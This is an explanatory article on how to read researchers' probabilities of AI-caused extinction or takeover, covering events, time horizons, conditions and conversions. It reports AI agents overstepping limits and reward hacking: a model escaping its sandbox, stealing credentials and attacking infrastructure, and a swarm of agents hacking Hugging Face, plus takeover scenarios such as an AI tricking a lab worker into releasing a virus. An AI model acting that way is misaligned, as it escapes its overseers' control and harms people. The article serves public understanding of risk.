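# Estimates of catastrophic AI risk by researchers at frontier labs: what the probabilities mean, how they differ from predictions, and how to report and use them

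## The September 2026 warnings and what they were about

Researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), sometimes state a probability that AI will kill all humans or escape human control. For years these estimates circulated mainly among specialists. They reached a mass audience in the second week of September 2026, after one researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and a colleague who still worked there supported him and gave a probability.

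Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a thread that the Hindustan Times reprinted at length in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to "self-improving superintelligence" and "gambling with our lives". His most widely shared line was that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press than they use in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to reach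 superintelligence first. He hoped the American labs would agree on a slower pace, and he thought that preventing a global race might take a step as drastic as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day. His exact wording matters because some news outlets later altered it. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, as CBS News quoted him in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed that Anthropic was making a real effort, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and he thought it unclear whether one was on the way. In a follow-up post, which the Hindustan Times also printed, he cited Anthropic's latest Risk Report and wrote,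 "I think the risk from present models is low." He was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", a process that he said was going faster than the company had expected.

Coxon described what other people in the industry think could happen by around 2030, while Hubinger gave his own probability for the period up to 2036. Hubinger used "we" for the belief that it could happen and "I personally" for the estimate of more than 10%. Financial Express pointed out that Anthropic itself had assigned no such probability to human extinction.

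Both men were talking about systems that do not exist yet. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," Coxon told CNN, in remarks that IBTimes Australia carried in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He thought current models could hack into things and do a lot of damage to infrastructure, but could not outsmart people on the scale that extinction would take. But he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. A low risk from present models is consistent with a high risk over ten years if one expects the models to change a great deal.

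### What the researchers fear

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour and goals match what its developers or users intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train a modern system and then test the result, rather than writing its goals into it line by line.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, gave the clearest short account of how this could go badly wrong. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, and explained his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). The post starts from two observations, one about the speed of AI research and the other about how labs train AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

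Labs train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a procedure scores what the agent does and training strengthens whatever scored well. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, so an agent may end up pursuing something that is merely correlated with reward. Christiano argues that this could lead it to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and cover its tracks. He thinks recent incidents have taken this beyond theory. Financial Express describes a controlled experiment in which Anthropic trained a model in an environment where it could exploit flaws in the reward system. During simulated cyber tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to finish its task. In a real attack in July 2026, a swarm of some 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to solve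 a problem, as the Los Angeles Times recounts in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

These cases are evidence that agents will overstep limits to complete a task, but not that people would be unable to stop them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report assessed that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

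Christiano's other observation explains how a present nuisance could become a catastrophe. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, does not exist. Hubinger, Coxon and Christiano all worry that it could be reached through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research better still. Christiano reasons that once AI does all of this research, every gain in training methods or algorithms directly increases the number and quality of the researchers looking for the next gain. But each discovery tends to be harder than the last, and experiments need scarce computing power. He calls the evidence on whether the feedback loop would outweigh these constraints very uncertain. If it does, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the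 Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to take over AI research fully within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.

A jump like that would, within a few months, make alignment technically harder and failures more harmful. Christiano expects that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it", and that "most people could die". These are separate claims. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. It need not involve extinction, the death of all humans, because people might survive with no say over what happens to them.

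In a footnote to his remark about irreversible loss of control, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called the figures a statement of "my subjective beliefs" rather than the output of a precise model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November he put the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10%. However, "takeover" and "loss of control" may not be quite the same event.

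### From lost control to deaths

In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Scripps News asked several people who expect AI to kill people how a program that nobody can switch off would end up doing so. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction, described a way that requires no malice. He said that if escaped systems were indifferent to people and had almost any goal that more computers would help them reach, they would rebuild the world to suit the computers, and humans could not survive in the result.

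Other accounts are more specific. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, found it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a laboratory worker into making and releasing a virus. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, told the BBC that such a system could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people". He also mentioned engineered viruses and cyberattacks. NDTV reported his remarks in *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

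Specialists in the relevant fields find much of this unconvincing. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that a working pathogen requires the right sequence, temperature, order and environment, and that a single failure ruins it. He said that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, and that the weapons are rare because access to materials is controlled. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, noted that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. She also objected that the argument is not open to disproof, as a scientific claim must be.

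Soares replies that the details don't matter, because a mind far beyond ours would find methods that nobody has thought of. Xing calls this "handwaving", and he has a point, because assuming a more capable system makes any particular obstacle matter less and the argument harder to check. Yet the obstacles that Xing and Khlaaf list have been tested only against human adversaries, and nobody knows how they would hold against a much more capable one. The disagreement is about how far intelligence alone can overcome physical security, slow chemistry and the police. This is the last step from a misaligned system to human extinction, and it has less evidence for or against it than any other step.

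### Deliberate misuse is a different danger

People could also use AI to kill on purpose. A terrorist group might ask a model for help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Axios treats such misuse as one of two broad paths to catastrophe, the other being loss of control. The two need different remedies. In misuse, the system does what its user intends, so aligning it better with the user would make things worse. The useful defences are models that refuse such requests and tight control over dangerous materials. In loss of control, the system pursues goals of its own, which is a problem even if everyone involved means well.

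The same virus can appear in both misuse and loss-of-control scenarios. In Larsen's example, a person does the laboratory work, but it counts as loss of control because nobody meant to start an epidemic. Quoted alone, Hubinger's figure could be taken to include misuse, since it covers AI killing all humans by any route. But the same post next discusses the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence, and his follow-up makes clear that he mainly meant uncontrolled systems.

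### How people received the warnings

Coxon's post had more than 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, which describes an online panic among people who had not known that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Politicians also took notice, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, called his colleagues to a briefing on AI's dangers.

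People inside the field were less surprised. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote of Anthropic that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research, according to CBS News.

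Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, presented Christiano and Hinton as supporting the warning. That is right in substance for Christiano, but he mentions neither Coxon nor Hubinger in his statement. Mint noted in *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano* that he also did not join in the criticism of particular companies.

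Hinton explicitly supported Hubinger's figure on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked him whether he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he answered, by NDTV's account, but he immediately added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He thought it very foolish to put the chance as low as 1%, and he confirmed his answer when Derbyshire read it back to him. He also told her that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *"AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听*. Anyone who cites Hinton in support of Hubinger's figure should report both his endorsement of its rough size and his caveat that nobody knows how to estimate it sensibly.

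Others were scornful. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that month that Hinton's forecasts had all been wrong and that his extinction figure had no basis in science or research, according to DoNews in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. After Christiano repeated his warning in a November lecture, Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, asked why people who believed such things were not "ripping the wires out of the walls". Many suspected a sales pitch because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. However, Mint noted in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* that Coxon had left before any of his own stock vested.

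### "p(doom)" and the questions behind a number

Much of the coverage called Hubinger's figure his "p(doom)", though he used the term in neither of his posts. In mathematics, P(X) is the probability of an event X, and "doom" here means an AI catastrophe of some kind. The earliest known use appears to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The term stayed among the forum's readers and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists, including Hinton, began to warn the public.

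"Doom" has no agreed definition. Axios explains that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Published estimates range from practically zero to more than 99%, partly because people are answering different questions. Hubinger's estimate is clearer than most because he specified an event and a time horizon.

Even so, a reader who meets a figure like his has several things to find out:

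- What exactly would have to happen? Hubinger's event is the death of all humans, Christiano's an irreversible loss of control.
- By when, counting from what date?
- Does the figure assume that something else happens first, such as the building of superintelligence?
- Is it one person's view or an employer's?
- Did the speaker say that the event will happen, or only how likely it seems?
- How did the speaker arrive at the number, and do people with other jobs, or with a tested record in forecasting, arrive at anything similar?
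- Has the outlet that reported it kept the event, the date and the speaker as they were?
- If the figure is roughly right, or even several times too high, what should anyone do about it?

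## How to read a stated probability: the event, the deadline and the conditions

An estimate is a stated probability that a described event will happen. To interpret a figure such as 10%, readers need to know the event, the horizon (the period the estimate covers) and any assumption behind it. People who give a figure on stage or in a post on X nearly always leave out at least one of these, and their audience fills the gap without noticing. It therefore helps to work out what the speaker claimed before asking whether the number is too high.

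### Which event

In September 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told an Axios event that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (Hindustan Times, *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*). In a videotaped interview a year later, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

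Amodei may be no more worried about extinction than Nanda, even though his figure is more than twice Nanda's minimum, because things could go really badly and still leave people alive. Hindustan Times mentions cyberattacks that take down power grids until social order breaks down, and a slow "enfeeblement" in which people cede control to machines until they can no longer steer their own future. Amodei's probability of extinction would be 10%, the same as Nanda's minimum, if everyone dies in four in ten of his bad futures, but 2.5% if everyone dies in only one in ten. The quotation doesn't give enough information to work out the actual share.

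The event is usually extinction, takeover or existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces a November 2026 lecture in which Paul Christiano defined takeover. He means a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge on Earth, as humans are today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. His definition doesn't require deaths, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process.

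Speakers sometimes widen the event in passing. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The words in parentheses add an unknown number of other outcomes to the event.

A broader event is at least as likely as any narrower event it includes. Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so a person who gives extinction more than 10% must also give existential catastrophe more than 10%. But a probability above 10% for existential catastrophe doesn't imply one above 10% for extinction.

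### By when

A deadline can be a calendar date, a rolling period such as "within ten years", or a period that starts only after another event, such as "within ten years of building powerful AI". Many figures have no deadline. Amodei's 25% and Nanda's 10%, for example, were reported without one, so they may cover the next decade, this century or all of the future.

Readers can also easily attach a time period to the wrong event. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI ends up killing everyone at about 50%, and wrote that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He did not say that the deaths would come within ten years, so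 "50% by 2036" would be a different and stronger claim.

### On what condition

A conditional probability is the probability of an event assuming that something else happens first. In this field, the assumption is usually that somebody builds a certain technology or that people behave in a certain way.

Christiano's lecture has an example of the second kind. He said there was a "high risk" of a takeover within three years but declined to put a number on it. He then said the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and that he hoped the real probability was much lower because they would not do that. His figure of about 50% is therefore conditional on people building AI that way. Rob Wiblin's introduction to the lectures gives a looser condition than Christiano's, putting the risk at perhaps 50% without significant additional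 precautions.

Irving's essay states his 50% without a condition, but by mid-October 2026 lists of such figures made it conditional on someone creating superintelligence. The difference may matter little to Irving himself, because he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he allows that it could take 10 to 20 (Reed, 2026, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*). To a reader who thinks superintelligence may never come, the two versions mean very different things.

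When a speaker states no condition, we naturally assume the figure takes everything into account, including the chance that nobody builds the technology or that governments step in. But people who expect superintelligence soon often give figures that assume it will be built, without saying so. If the speaker can still be reached, it is worth asking whether the figure depends on that assumption.

### Point, range or bound

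"At least 10%" is a lower bound, so it is true of someone who believes 11% and of someone who believes 70%. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* was posted on an online forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). A commenter on the report complained that effective altruists had a record of low-balling their public figures for AI. One example was a 2016 essay in which Holden Karnofsky, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI a probability of "at least 10%" within 20 years. The commenter objected that he had mentioned only the lower bound. A cautious author may choose a bound because it is easier to defend, but readers tend to remember the number and forget the "at least".

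Ranges are hard to interpret. Lists give 10–90% for Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and now does alignment research at Anthropic, and 50% for Irving, but the two may hold almost the same opinion. Glavred, a Russian-language news site relaying the Daily Express, quotes Irving as explaining that he said "10–90%" for some years because he did not feel able to place the risk more exactly within that range. He then decided that the honest thing was to give the middle.

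Karnofsky also appears at 10–90%, but his range describes which estimates he finds reasonable rather than giving his own. In an August 2022 essay about a near-future scenario, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%.

Some estimates are given as comparisons. Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, told Axios that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Both probabilities are unknown, so the comparison yields a number only if someone first estimates the probability of nuclear war.

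### Whose view, and from when

A speaker may give a personal figure or a company's. A personal figure may reflect the arguments alone, or it may also allow for disagreement from other informed people. Geoffrey Hinton has given both kinds of personal figure. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes him as saying that if he were advising governments he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In an April 2024 question session he said that he actually thought the existential risk was "more than 50%". Lists now label the higher figure his independent impression and give 10–20% as his all-things-considered view. Anyone who quotes only one should say which it is.

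Estimates often carry the wrong date. A widely copied list gives Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, an estimate of 5–50% dated May 2025. The figure comes from a written interview on the forum LessWrong in May 2011, and the 2025 date is when an editor looked it up. Legg may still hold that view, but in 2011 he had not seen any of the systems that worry people now.

Comparing a person's successive figures can expose a problem with one of them. In August 2026, after leaving Google DeepMind, Alex Turner gave a 25% probability of "doom" in an interview with Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. In October, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), Turner told a conference that there was a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years. Extinction within ten years is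 normally a narrower event than "doom", so the October figure ought to be lower, yet it is higher. Turner may have become more worried in those two months, the August figure may have covered a shorter period, or the tabloid may have reported a more specific event than Turner described. Until someone finds a recording of the talk, the August figure is safer to use.

### Hubinger's sentence

Evan Hubinger's estimate is clearer than most because it gives both an event and a deadline. CBS News quoted him as writing that AI "could kill all humans" and adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

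The event is AI causing the death of every human. A takeover that left survivors would not count. On a strict reading, neither would a plague that spared a few thousand people. The 10% is the probability that AI will kill everyone, because the ten-year deadline would not make sense if "it" meant only that AI *could* do so.

The deadline is about September 2036. "The next decade" could also mean the 2030s, but "within" makes ten years from the statement the more natural reading. On either reading, the deaths have to come before the deadline, so if people lost control of AI in 2035 and died in 2045, Hubinger's event would not have happened in time.

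He stated no condition, so his figure, taken at face value, already allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence by 2036 and the chance that someone solves alignment first. It is his own view, given as a lower bound in September 2026.

GDN Online pointed out that he did not explain how AI would wipe people out. His follow-up post suggests that he mainly meant loss of control, but he did not say whether his estimate also covered deliberate misuse. He also did not say how far above 10% he would put the probability.

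### Figures from people who have worked at the labs

Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that conditions, time horizons and definitions of "doom" vary too much for easy comparison. The table below shows those differences. It marks estimates from before 2026 as old, because the people who gave them had not yet seen the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face or the other incidents that researchers now cite as evidence.

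| Who | Figure and wording | When | Event | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | ">10% within the next decade" | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10%, "ridiculously high" | September 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | "about a 50% chance we all die" | October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None for the deaths | None in his sentence; lists add "if superintelligence is created" |
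| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | 25% | August 2026 | "Doom" | Not given with the number | Not given with the number |
| Alex Turner | One in three, as reported by a tabloid | October 2026 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | None reported |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | "something like a coin flip" | November 2026 | AI takeover | None stated | People build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
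| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25%, "really, really badly" | September 2025 (old) | Undefined | None reported | None reported |
| Benjamin Mann, Anthropic | 0–10% | July 2025 (old) | "Doom" | Not given with the number | Not given with the number |
| David Duvenaud, formerly Anthropic | 85% | April 2025 (old) | "Doom" | Not given with the number | Not given with the number |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly OpenAI | 70–80% | April 2025 (old) | "Doom" | Not given with the number | Not given with the number |
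| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Under 0.01% | April 2024 (old) | "Doom" | Not given with the number | Not given with the number |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI | 10–90% | July 2023 (old) | "Doom" | Not given with the number | Not given with the number |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 5–50% | May 2011 (very old) | "Doom" | Not given with the number | Not given with the number |

The figures in the rows for Mann, Duvenaud, Kokotajlo, LeCun, Leike and Legg circulate without a stated event, deadline or conditions. Each comes from a longer interview or exchange in which the speaker may well have explained what he meant. Anyone who wants to rely on one of them should check the original first. Without that context, the figures show only that estimates by people who have worked at these companies range from practically zero to 85%.

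Some well-known statements don't belong in the table because they contain no probability. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, reports that Sam Altman answered "Yes" in October 2025 when asked whether he still saw superintelligence as the greatest threat to mankind's existence. Someone could hold that view and still think the threat is very small, as long as they think the other threats are smaller. Some lists enter Altman at ">0%", which is uninformative because nearly any event has a probability above zero.

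### One person, three numbers

Christiano showed in 2023 how much depends on the event. That April, on the *Bankless* podcast, he spoke of "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. In the same interview he gave "a 10 to 20% chance" of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, as Fortune (2023) reported. Some people took the numbers the wrong way, so he published a short post called "My views on 'doom'", in which he answered several versions of the question separately. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, sets out his figures with their components:

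| Event | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

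By "powerful AI" he meant AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

These events overlap, so adding 22, 20 and 46 would count some futures two or three times. The 46% can be split into four groups that do not overlap: an 11% chance of a takeover in which most people die within the ten years, an 11% chance of a takeover in which they don't, a 9% chance that most people die without a takeover, and a 15% chance that the future is ruined in some other way. As a commenter on Young's post pointed out, the remaining 54% includes bad futures as well as good ones. A dictatorship that lasted a thousand years and then ended would be terrible but not irreversible.

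None of the three headline numbers is a probability of extinction. Christiano explained in the comments that by "most humans" he meant more than half. His probability of everyone dying in that period was therefore at most 20%, and probably lower. Yet lists give his p(doom) as 50%. Someone who compares that with Hubinger's "more than 10%" will think Christiano was far more pessimistic, but their estimates for the event Hubinger described may have been close. Even that comparison is rough, because Christiano's ten years start when powerful AI arrives, and Hubinger's started in September 2026.

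Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The difference between his 20% and his 22% is therefore meaningless, but the difference between 20% and 46% probably is meaningful, because the 46% also includes bad futures in which most people survive.

The discussion under the post also shows how much a condition can change an estimate. The 22% took into account the efforts he expected people to make to prevent a takeover. When asked about a world without those efforts, he gave about 50% for a takeover by human-built systems, compared with 15% with the efforts. He gave perhaps 80–90% if the neglect went on indefinitely. He doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario, because so much depends on what counts as effort, and voluntary measures are hard to distinguish from government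 regulation.

This helps in judging how far his views have moved since. His coin flip of November 2026 is much closer to the 2023 figure for a world that makes no effort than to the "50-50 chance of doom" from the podcast. By that comparison, he has hardly changed his mind about how dangerous careless development would be. The timing has changed, though. He gave no dates in 2023, but in September 2026 he put an irreversible loss of control within three years at 15%. Chivers quoted only his sentence about a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term", which gives no number.

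### Converting between horizons

Probability estimates with different time horizons can be hard to compare. If the risk is the same every year, readers can convert an estimate exactly from one horizon to another.

Call the yearly risk *r*. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The risk over *T* years is whatever is left:

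risk over *T* years = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*

If the risk over a decade is 10%, the chance of surviving the decade is 0.9. The tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%. Over three such decades, the chance of surviving is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the risk is about 27%. Multiplying 10% by three gives 30%, which is too high because the second decade's risk applies only if people survive the first. The error is small when the risk is low, but a 50% risk per decade would become an impossible 150% over thirty years.

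| Stated risk over ten years | Constant yearly risk | Risk over thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51% | 14% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 27% |
| 25% | 2.8% | 58% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 88% |

Hinton would have given governments a figure of 10% over 20 years. The same method converts this to about 5.1% a decade, roughly half of Hubinger's minimum. Converting a bound gives another bound, so "more than 10%" a decade becomes "more than 1.05%" a year.

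A constant yearly risk suits dangers like asteroid impacts, where next year looks much like this one, but it fits AI badly. Hubinger thinks that present models pose a low risk and worries about systems that don't exist yet. He presumably places a large part of the 10% late in the decade, so "about 1% in the coming year" would attribute to him an estimate he didn't make. Christiano's figures don't fit a constant yearly risk either. He gave loss of control a probability of 4% over one year and 15% over three. A steady 4% a year would make only 11.5% over three years, so he must expect more risk in the second and third years, averaging nearly 6% each.

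Extending a probability to a longer period can also overstate the risk. Suppose all the danger is confined to the few years when superintelligence first appears. If those years are certain to fall within the next decade, a 10% risk over ten years is also a 10% risk over thirty.

The same happens when the 10% comes from not knowing how hard alignment is. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that alignment is so hard that disaster is certain within the decade, and a 90% chance that it is easy enough that disaster never comes. Surviving the decade would then show that alignment was easy, and no further risk would remain. Irving seems to have something like this in mind, since he expects his probability to stay between 10% and 90% until we have either lived through it or not.

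Whatever the pattern of risk, the probability of the same event, counted from the same starting date, cannot be lower over a longer horizon. Hubinger's statement therefore implies a probability of more than 10% over thirty years, but not necessarily 27%. Figures with no horizon, such as Amodei's and Nanda's, cannot be converted to a specific one.

### Removing a condition

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that everyone dies if superintelligence exists. To work out the chance that everyone dies within some period, a reader also needs the probability that superintelligence arrives in that period. If that probability is 40%, and there is no such risk without superintelligence, the answer is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%.

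The full calculation has a second term for the futures in which superintelligence does not arrive, which have a probability of 60% here. If weaker AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone in those futures, say through an engineered virus, the second term is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and the total rises to 23%. Leaving out this term means assuming that misuse and other dangers from weaker AI add almost nothing to the risk.

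The conditional probability can also be calculated from the unconditional one. Someone who puts the risk of extinction over the decade at 10%, gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving in that time and sees no other route to extinction must put the risk at 20% if it does arrive.

The multiplication is a mistake if the figure was never conditional. Taken as written, Irving's essay gives 50% as his overall chance, so multiplying it by 0.4 would apply the same discount twice. Multiplying one person's 50% by another person's 40% is also a mistake, because the result may be an estimate that neither of them holds, and they may mean different things by "superintelligence".

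Timing can also make the 20% wrong. It is too high if superintelligence arrives within the decade but the deaths come later, since a system built in the ninth year might do its damage in the twelfth. It can also be too low. The 50% risk "if superintelligence is created" is an average over early and late arrivals, and early ones may be more dangerous because less alignment research will have been done. Suppose that superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving within the decade and a 40% chance of arriving later, with a 70% risk of extinction if it comes early and 30% if it comes late. The average risk if it ever arrives is still 50%, but only early arrivals count towards the risk for the decade, which is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%.

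## How to tell an estimate from a prediction

A prediction is a statement that an event will or won't happen, while an estimate gives the event a probability. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" is an estimate of the probability that AI will kill all humans by September 2036. He did not predict that it will or that it won't. His figure is consistent with an almost 90% chance that it won't, and if his own probability of extinction is below 50%, he thinks survival is more likely.

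Sceptics make predictions too. Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia sees "zero chance" that AI will end humanity, which amounts to predicting that it won't. When Scripps News asked Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project whether he had any doubts that the current path leads to superintelligence, he answered with a prediction: "It's going to happen unless we take deliberate steps to stop it."

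Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made a claim that falls between an estimate and a prediction. In Persuasion's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he explained the title of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said that if anyone builds an AI that is better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everybody on the planet dies. This is close to a prediction because it picks one outcome over all the others, but it is conditional, and "most likely" allows for other outcomes. Soares told Exame that the title should be read like a warning that passengers will die if their bus goes over a cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, but it makes sense to stop the bus before discussing the exact odds.

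He has also given a figure without the condition: "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point," as quoted in Business Today's *'AI could end humanity in...'*. But he added "I don't think it's inevitable", according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. His figure is an estimate, like Hubinger's, but anyone who gives a probability above 50% expects the event to happen.

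A forecast is a probability attached to a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, so that people can score it later. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, gave a 30% probability on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Metaculus is a website where each question comes with a rule, set in advance, for settling it. The figure appears in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Hubinger's estimate would be hard to score as a forecast, because nobody would be left to record the outcome if the event happened.

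A scenario is a detailed story about one way events could go. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells such a story about an imaginary company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task within a year. It has two endings and calls the story "one of many possible futures". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the real future would probably be quite different in many ways.

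A scenario can be a best guess and still be improbable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the team wrote down what they thought was most likely on the big questions, then filled in details they knew were unlikely. For instance, they had to give the AI systems a particular goal, and he recalled putting only about 10% or 20% on the one they chose. Even when every detail is likely, the whole story can be unlikely. If a story has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

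The year in the title of AI 2027 caused similar trouble. When it was published, 2027 was the team's modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work). Their median dates, by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were later. AI Futures Project gives 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Several newspapers wrote as though the team had been confident of 2027, then compared that year with the team's newer medians, which made the change of mind look bigger than it was.

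### What a probability can mean when an event happens only once

The most familiar kind of probability is a frequency. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the probability of drawing a white ball is 40%. You can check this by drawing many times, putting the ball back each time, and counting the white ones. You can't check a probability of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and we have no collection of similar planets on which to count how often AI killed everyone. If probabilities can only be frequencies, Hubinger's number is meaningless.

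People who give such figures nearly always mean a credence, or degree of belief. Someone with a 10% credence in an event is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the only black ball from an urn of ten. A credence may rest on years of study or on very little. Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who gives such figures himself, told CNN that they are "a wild guess".

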